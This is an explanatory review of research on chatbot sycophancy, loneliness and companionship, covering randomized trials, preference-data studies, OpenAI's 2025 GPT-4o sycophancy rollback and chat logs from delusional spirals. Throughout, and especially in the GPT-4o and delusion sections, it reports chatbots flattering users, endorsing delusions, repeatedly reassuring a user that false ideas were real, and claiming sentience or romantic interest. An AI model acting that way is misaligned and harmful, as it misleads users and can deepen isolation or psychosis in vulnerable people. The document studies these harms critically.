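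The two trials varied the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues list no measure of attachment style. They found that people who were sadder at parting from the chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and that this link was slightly stronger with relationship-seeking versions. But the trial produced that sadness, so it can't be used to measure a trait people had beforehand.

Fang and colleagues reported in the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people with stronger attachment tendencies ended up lonelier. The later abstract instead links dependence on the chatbot with trusting it and being drawn to it socially. Both are associations across the whole sample, so they do not show whether the engaging voice affected some people more than others.

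The only result that compares chatbots in this way points in the opposite direction. According to Phang and colleagues, people who started out highly dependent became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. However, their starting level was measured at the end of the first week, after they had used the assigned chatbot for several days, and the later paper found no overall effect of the voices. The result is therefore weak evidence either way.

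So no study yet shows that the same companionship-reinforcing behaviour creates a stronger bond in anxiously attached people than in others. The idea is still plausible, and testing it would mostly mean adding a short attachment questionnaire before a trial like that of Kirk and colleagues, but the trial would need many participants. Kirk and colleagues estimated an effect of 5.8 points, give or take 2.6, on the intention to seek AI companionship. If the sample were split into a more anxious and a less anxious half, the margin on the difference between their effects would be twice as large, about 5.3 points. An effect of 8.5 points in one half and 3.2 in the other would only just be distinguishable from chance.

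### The case for benefit

A lonely person may benefit from growing attached to a chatbot. Ciriello and colleagues cite a study in which a week with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. In other studies they cite, short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness and anxiety among university students, and frequent use of smart speakers reduced loneliness among older people living alone.

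UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later, less encouraging experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better or worse than the journal. But the researchers had found a willing partner for each student who texted a person, which many lonely people lack, so the journal is the fairer comparison for someone with nobody to text.

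Over longer periods, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. Each direction therefore has some support, but from different measures, and a bad year could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

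People can rely strongly on a chatbot without being harmed. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversation histories from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, donated by 110 adults. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63% of the histories, but signs of harm in only 10.5%. The second figure could be too low, because harm that happens away from the app may not appear in the chat. The researchers conclude that a single sign of reliance means little, and that there is more reason to worry when several recur together, for instance when someone is distressed, trusts their own judgement less and has few other people to turn to.

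## Three weeks of affirming advice and satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could affect someone's relationships even if they never grow attached to it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his cousin's wedding, and gets a sympathetic answer within seconds. The friend he would normally ask is at work until six, wants to know what the cousin did, and may think he should have gone. He may then find the friend less satisfying to talk to, even though the friend hasn't changed, because he now compares the friend with the chatbot.

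### How a friend can seem worse without changing

People seem to want to be known more than they want to know others. Schroeder and Fishbach (2024), in *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction*, asked 406 people how accurately a parent or sibling knew their moods, goals and opinions, and how accurately they knew the relative's. Feeling known predicted their satisfaction with the relationship better than feeling that they knew the relative. Further studies found the same for romantic partners and friends. The pattern disappeared in relationships where people received little support, which suggests that people value being known partly because it helps others support them.

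A chatbot suits this lopsided preference because users can feel known without knowing anyone in return. Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017) note in *Toward understanding understanding* that people's sense of being understood is only modestly related to whether others understand them. A reply that merely agrees may therefore make users feel about as understood as one that shows insight.

Whether a given amount of understanding satisfies someone depends on what they expect. Finkel, Simpson and Eastwick (2017), in *The Psychology of Close Relationships*, trace this idea to the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who in 1959 called the outcome a person believes they deserve from a relationship their comparison level. In simplified form:

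satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

Suppose, using invented numbers, that talking to a friend gives a person 8 points of comfort and takes 2 points of effort, and that the person expects a net benefit of 4. Their satisfaction is 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. If a chatbot raises the expectation to 5, satisfaction falls to 1. If explaining things to the friend also starts to feel like 3 points of effort, satisfaction falls to 0, even though the friend is as kind as before.

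Finkel and colleagues treat attractive alternatives as a separate principle. An alternative can draw people away from a relationship they still enjoy. Chatbots that raise people's comparison level, the standard by which they judge their relationships, should make them less satisfied with their friends, while chatbots that offer a good alternative should change where they go for advice.

Other tendencies work against both effects. Finkel and colleagues describe evidence that people's ideals shift over time to match the partner they have, and that committed people play down the appeal of alternatives. Most of this research concerns romantic couples, so separate evidence is needed to show that it applies to chatbots.

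### From one conversation to twelve

Between January and April 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues looked for such effects with GPT-4o. They first asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support when discussing a personal situation, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. People associated emotional support and esteem support (reassurance about their worth) mainly with friends and family. In a second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and the affirming one gave them more emotional and esteem support.

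In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally turn to, talked to one of two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood than those who had talked to the other one, by 0.18 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the affirming group would expect more effort about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how the real conversations would have gone.

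The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The challenging chatbot was the neutral one with a hidden earlier exchange asking it to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning. Participants with a chatbot had four conversations a week, 12 in total, of 7 to 20 turns each, and chose their topics from 16 prompts about personal advice.

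People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. Among participants with the affirming chatbot, this preference nearly disappeared over the three weeks. It was 0.19 standard deviations weaker than among participants whose chatbot did not affirm them. Participants with the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the comparison group. They did not spend less time with others, and their mood was no better or worse than that of participants with the other chatbots.

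This fits the comparison account, in which the same friends come to seem less rewarding, better than it fits the idea that chatbots do harm by taking up time people would otherwise spend with friends.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the results to how understood the chatbot made people feel. They support this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether the chatbot's effect on an outcome shrinks after accounting for a possible step in between, here the feeling of being understood. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between chatbots because the researchers didn't assign that feeling at random. Someone who enjoys talking about themselves might feel more understood by any chatbot and also be keener to use it again, even if feeling understood didn't make them keener.

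Another, simpler explanation for the drop in satisfaction is that participants followed the affirming chatbot's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. Someone who took this advice and refused to help a friend move house might have had a worse week with that friend even if their standards hadn't changed. Separating the two explanations would require an affirming chatbot that makes people feel understood but still recommends helping with the move.

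### How much weight the trial can bear

The effects are small. A drop of 0.19 points is about 3% of the scale's range, and people who score 5.51 are still fairly happy with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects last and ordinary use also produces them, but the trial could not establish either.

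Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The four main outcomes were the preference for advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and people's tendency to see themselves in a flattering light. When researchers measure many things, a small difference in an exploratory one is more likely to be a fluke, so the satisfaction finding needs to be replicated in a study where satisfaction is a main outcome. The result on advice is firmer because the researchers had committed to that outcome in advance. However, the question before the trial was about chatbots in general, while the weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so subtracting one answer from the other doesn't give a reliable measure of change. An analysis that took the earlier answers into account led to the same conclusion.

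The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so it provides no weekly baseline. This makes it harder to tell whether an affirming chatbot lowers people's satisfaction with their friends or a less affirming one raises it a little, for instance by prompting them to see a friend's side. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues have a more serious version of this problem.

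Ibrahim and colleagues chose prompts about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval can do harm in such cases, and the chatbots' replies were likely to differ most there. Someone who mostly asks about recipes and job applications will get less of this approval. The affirming chatbot was instructed to affirm, and the neutral one had validating language edited out, so neither was a default chatbot. A default one probably falls between them, so its effect would be smaller than the full difference measured.

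All the chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well behind the models available when the trial took place. Newer models may affirm less by default. They may also be better at making people feel understood, and stored memory could help with this because users wouldn't have to explain themselves again. The trial therefore can't show whether the effect is growing or shrinking with newer products.

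Three weeks may be too short for people to change how they spend their time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a weak indirect link between chatbot use and well-being. Through time spent with others, one standard deviation more chatbot use goes with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

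Zhang and colleagues see this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human contact. But they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so a recent break-up could explain all three. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up, and users of a companion app may differ from people asking for advice. The year-long survey therefore doesn't contradict the trial, but it is a reason to repeat the trial over a longer period.

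### No sign of a vulnerable minority

The trial could also detect whether the effects differed between groups of people. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to test whether they were stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. The effects on the main outcomes did not vary with any of these traits. In the third study, the effect also did not depend on how close people were to the person they had named.

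This counts against the common view that affirming chatbots harm only a few lonely, trusting people. Companies could concentrate on finding and protecting those few, but a small shift across ordinary users would require changing the chatbot itself. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy affects even the median user.

The data don't quite support that conclusion. With about 340 people in each group, the trial would probably not detect the difference if the effect were 0.30 in people with weak ties and 0.08 in people with strong ones. The average also doesn't show how much the median person changed, because a large change in a few people and a slight change in everyone can produce the same average. The trial may not have measured the traits that matter.

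The benefit of AI support may depend on whether the person wanted it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, and then talked to one or the other. The AI's advantage came mainly from people who had wanted an AI and got one. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI did not rate it as more empathic than human partners, though they were more satisfied than some of the people who had talked to a human. An automated rating suggested that the AI's replies were no more empathic when people had chosen it, so the difference was in how people received them. However, the human partners were strangers, who are easier for an AI to outdo than old friends.

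A null result for these traits also can't rule out severe harm to a few people, because a trial of this size would mostly miss them. Mild dissatisfaction could be widespread while delusions and crises occur mostly in a small group.

The trial provides little evidence about a feedback loop between user and chatbot, because the researchers again fixed each chatbot's stance. People may also enter a slower loop, in which they find their friends less satisfying, turn to the chatbot more, and then find their friends even less satisfying. Three weeks of assigned sessions can't show this because participants did not decide how often to chat. The fifth study, in which just over half of the participants chose the affirming chatbot over the other two, suggests that many people would not avoid it.

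### Is friction with other people useful?

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks people lose a chance to learn when advice becomes this easy. Her commentary on the quarrel experiments, *In defense of social friction*, appeared in *Science* in 2026. Friction here means the disagreement, misunderstanding and awkwardness of dealing with people who see things differently. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Someone who hears that their joke was hurtful can apologise and choose better next time. If a chatbot assures them that the other person was oversensitive, they don't learn this, and with enough such assurances they become worse at getting along with people.

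In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) extend the argument to loneliness, which they compare to hunger or pain. Feeling lonely prompts people to ring a friend they haven't seen in months or accept an invitation they would normally decline. A chatbot that soothes the feeling may also remove this motivation to see other people.

The argument is persuasive about honest criticism but less so about friction in general, because people learn nothing from much of it. Finkel and colleagues report that openly confronting a serious problem is distressing at first but tends to help couples over time, though it often does harm when partners lack the skill to respond well. A gentler, less direct approach can work better for problems that are minor or that nobody can fix. Contempt and stonewalling are forms of friction too, and they predict divorce. Conflict seems to do less damage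 when people feel their partner understands them, so feeling understood may be part of what makes a disagreement useful.

Zohar and colleagues accept that friction helps only in moderation. They add that denying a chatbot's company to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends would be cruel, since she has little need to learn how to get along with others. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning how to make friends. Perry also considers young and isolated people most at risk, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The trial found no larger effect in people with weak social ties, but it recruited only adults, so it did not test the concern about adolescents.

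The trial also doesn't test Perry's central claim. The neutral chatbot neither challenged nor flattered people, so comparing it with the affirming one shows the effect of added approval rather than missing criticism. Participants also saw their friends as much as before, and presumably still argued with them. To find out whether people lose social skills, researchers would have to follow them for much longer and observe how they handle a real disagreement, preferably with the other person there to give their own account.

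## GPT-4o and the effect of user approval on training

In the trials of warmth and affirming advice, researchers decided how agreeable each chatbot would be. Companies make that decision for ordinary products, based partly on which replies people rate highly and which versions they keep using. People's taste for agreement can therefore make a chatbot more agreeable. This feedback loop takes months and depends on a company's training methods and commercial decisions as well as on conversations.

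### Do ratings reward agreement?

In an early test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from data the company had collected for training. In each pair, a person had marked one reply as more helpful. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and the researchers checked which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

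For 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers compared a reply that explained the mistake with a persuasive one that endorsed it. They tended to choose the explanation, though less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up, so when they chose the wrong reply, it had probably fooled them.

The model that predicted ratings during Claude 2's training did worse. It scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above a full explanation 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement. Sharma and colleagues also found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 on predicted ratings. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier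 training on human writing and example answers had probably contributed.

In October 2026, researchers at Meta looked again at the ratings and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model grade replies from three datasets of human preferences (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). The last column of the table covers claims about morality or relationships that the grader judged invalid. It gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

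| Who chose between the replies | Preferred the more agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

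In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. When one reply was more agreeable, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence that raters generally prefer flattery is weak.

The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the exception. Visitors to that site vote on answers to their own questions, so they have a personal reason to want agreement that a hired annotator lacks. This may explain the difference, though the three collections also differ in their topics and replies. The Chatbot Arena figure may be the most relevant one for a commercial product, because a chatbot's thumbs-up button also collects opinions from the person who asked.

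Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. If agreement adds a little to a reply's predicted score, an agreeing reply always scores higher than one that is otherwise equally good, and training keeps pushing the chatbot towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this kind of gradual build-up when language models scored replies against written criteria. They trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained further copies with criteria for the opposite values. The difference in unwarranted agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%).

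The researchers had picked values that were likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, the experiment shows that replacing human raters with software does not necessarily solve the problem. The instructions Claude Opus received for writing the criteria did not mention sycophancy, yet its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". Neither study compared chatbots trained on different people's ratings.

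### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a year old, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

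OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

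The GPT-4o update is some of the best evidence that user approval can make a real product more sycophantic, because OpenAI could compare the model before and after the change. It doesn't show how much the feedback buttons contributed, because the update also changed how the chatbot used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the measurements others would need to check it.

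User approval also affected the decision to release the update. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI says that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, suggests a clearer warning. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts may describe the same event, since a complaint about tone could have been about sycophancy,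 though OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving the milder account.

The problem also predated the April update. Drawing on the same investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The update therefore probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, and the rollback would have removed only the increase.

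### When users wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Accounts lost the older models without notice as soon as they received the new one (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and Altman soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He also promised to make GPT-5 "warmer", according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*.

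Altman wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies. According to ITPro, he saw GPT-4o's sycophancy as one possible reason. Users also had other complaints. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) connected the protest with the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman mentioned people who had built their work around the old models.

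The pressure continued into the autumn. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition from other companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which cites the New York Times investigation. Users were not connecting emotionally with GPT-5, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had previously restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Users' attachment to GPT-4o's manner thus kept the model available for about six more months and influenced the manner of later models.

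OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the company responded to these users, though a company also benefits from appearing to listen. It is weaker evidence that their protest made later models more sycophantic, because a model can become warmer without agreeing with users more, although the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained did both. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.2 extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship some people had with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's remaining users resented them (Fortune, 2026). One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

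By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may have been several times higher, because ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by then. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity, since only paying customers could get it back. Even so, a small minority influenced the manner of a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and its members had much more reason to organise a protest than people who are mildly irritated by flattery.

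### An accuracy-first chatbot that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people want as much agreement as they can get. They compared four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, whereas most experiments have compared only two or three. One was the default version. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed only very gently. The strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

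The researchers first ran all four through published tests. In one, they described the same Reddit dispute from each side and counted how often the chatbot found both people not at fault. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answers and argued for a wrong one.

| Test | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
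| Disputes in which it cleared both sides | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Correct answers to general questions, without pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The last row shows that the instructions changed only how the model treated the user, not its knowledge. Even the default version assessed a poem, argument or piece of mathematics more positively 95% of the time when the user said they liked it, slightly more often than either sycophantic version did.

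Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about three policies: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on 5-point scales. Average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26 respectively. After statistical adjustment, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, and it also scored clearly lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

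Naveed and Fain found no reliable difference between the default and either sycophantic version on any of the three ratings. After adjustment, satisfaction with the sycophantic versions was 0.12 to 0.17 points below the default, too little to distinguish from zero. With about 50 people per version and an average already above 4 out of 5, the study could easily have missed a small gain.

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 3.6% with the default. The evidence for this difference is borderline after accounting for the number of comparisons. Lower confidence may be a benefit, since people can reasonably become less sure of a contested policy after hearing objections to it.

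In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person drafted an email alone, got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice, and then revised the draft. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups. Another language model graded the emails without knowing which chatbot had helped. Quality improved by about 0.3 points out of 5, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. The complaints may have been too simple for better feedback to make a difference.

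Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy-approval gap, but it doesn't show that people reject the truth, because the accuracy scores came from automated tests while the ratings came from conversations about policies with no correct answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the bluntness rather than the disagreement. Testing a version that disagreed as often but more politely would help separate the two.

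### How much agreement do people want?

The results of three other experiments seem to conflict. In the first quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated agreeing replies an estimated 0.63 points higher in quality than disagreeing ones, about 9% of the maximum score of 7. They also rated themselves 0.82 points more likely to return for advice.

In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o (affirming, neutral and challenging), in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming version, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.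 Those who picked the challenging version more often said it gave objective advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found the reverse. After short chats about economic decisions, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default, on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that more flattery would sell better.

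The four results fit together once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Experiment | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | Which people liked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told people they were wrong | Told people they were right | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirming | More agreeable, for 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first | Default | More agreeable |
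| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | More sycophantic than default | Less agreeable, by a little |

People preferred the more agreeable chatbot when the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary product, but not when the alternative was an ordinary product. Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to roughly the level of default models, then level off or fall slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already adjusted their models to this level. Two other results show a similar pattern. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked moderate warmth more than maximum warmth, and Yu and Rau found that trust was highest towards the middle of their range from critical to gushing.

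Another possible explanation is the subject of the conversation. In both experiments where people clearly preferred the affirming side, they were discussing personal problems, while people discussing a savings account or a plastics ban may have less use for support. Offering people a choice between a default and a more affirming chatbot for advice on their own lives would distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet. If approval does level off, companies have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic than they are, but would get lower user ratings if they made them much less so.

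People also like chatbots for reasons other than sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again, a much larger difference than extra sycophancy made. A company may therefore be able to make its chatbot less agreeable but more popular by also making it more useful.

An average preference also hides large differences between people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions among about 54,000 users of a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by pretending to be someone else or by proposing ideas they knew to be bad. Others, often isolated or in distress, deliberately sought affirmation. The researchers found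 the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study can't show how common either attitude is. But it suggests that the people who most want affirmation may also be those whom unwarranted agreement could hurt most, which makes it hard to choose one default for everyone.

### Measuring and reducing sycophancy since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. User feedback has remained important, however. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI said that the changes in tone and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback.

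Outside measurements show little sign of a general decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more arguments for what the user was leaning toward than against it. They found no reliable rise or fall in sycophancy since 2024. The test messages concerned economic decisions, so they would not detect an improvement limited to personal advice or delusions.

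Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found much larger differences between models when they looked only at unwarranted agreement. They gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to elicit it, including false claims and inflated views of the user's own work. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with several Claude models close to zero. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy a great deal. Two of the 14 were Meta's own Llama models, so the company was partly measuring its own products, although it published the code. Some of the others, such as GPT-4o, were no longer available in ChatGPT. The figures also can't be used to estimate how often people meet unwarranted agreement in ordinary use.

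The models gave in most often, at an average rate of 34.2%, when a message signalled that the user did not want disagreement. The rate was 14.0% when the user seemed receptive. This pattern resembles moderation, but it concerns the models' replies, not anyone's beliefs.

Adding stored information about the user, as a one-paragraph profile just before the message, raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user, not from the extra text. In 2025, OpenAI said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiment provides some evidence of one, though its users were invented and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile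 from the message.

Sycophancy remains a problem in personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for guidance, which found that sycophancy occurred most often in relationship advice. Although Anthropic was studying its own product, the result was unflattering. The study also found that users can push a chatbot towards validating them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that letting users choose a chatbot's personality will solve the problem, since most of their participants chose the affirming version after trying the alternatives.

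## Delusions in chat logs and patient records

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, used ChatGPT to help with his son's homework. After three weeks and more than 300 hours of conversation, he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became fixated on the idea, grew anxious and paranoid, and lost sleep and appetite. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the case without naming him.

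Olisaeloka and colleagues note that these episodes often begin with everyday tasks. People come to trust a chatbot because it is useful, then bring it larger or more personal questions and trust those answers too. Brooks moved from schoolwork to ideas of his own, which ChatGPT praised. The New York Times obtained his chat history and found that he asked more than 50 times whether it was all real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He lost faith in the formula after describing it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which did not have the earlier conversation and rated the formula's chances as close to zero.

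Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, began by asking whether reality is a computer simulation and came to believe that he was trapped in one. Like Brooks, he eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him but carried on, although such suspicion greatly weakens the chatbot's influence in the formal model of spirals. Brooks took his doubts to ChatGPT itself, so he got more agreement from the same source instead of an independent check.

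### What 19 people's chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns in such conversations. They studied the same 19 people, many from a support group, whose logs Mehta and colleagues used for their statistical model. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for about 12%.

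The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, and had Gemini 3 Flash check every message against them. Human raters then judged 20 messages per code without seeing Gemini's answers. The rates below are averages across the 19 people, so that the heaviest user, who accounts for 31% of all messages, doesn't dominate them.

| What the message contained | Share of messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
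|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's messages** | | |
| Praise or encouragement | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Mystical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Claim that the user or the ideas have grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claim to an ability the chatbot lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
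| Romantic interest in the user | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| **User's messages** | | |
| Treating the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

Some of these rates are probably too high. Human raters confirmed nearly all the claims of sentience that Gemini had flagged, but fewer than a third of the claims of grand significance. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, Gemini found a match in 49, while a majority of human raters found one in only 25.

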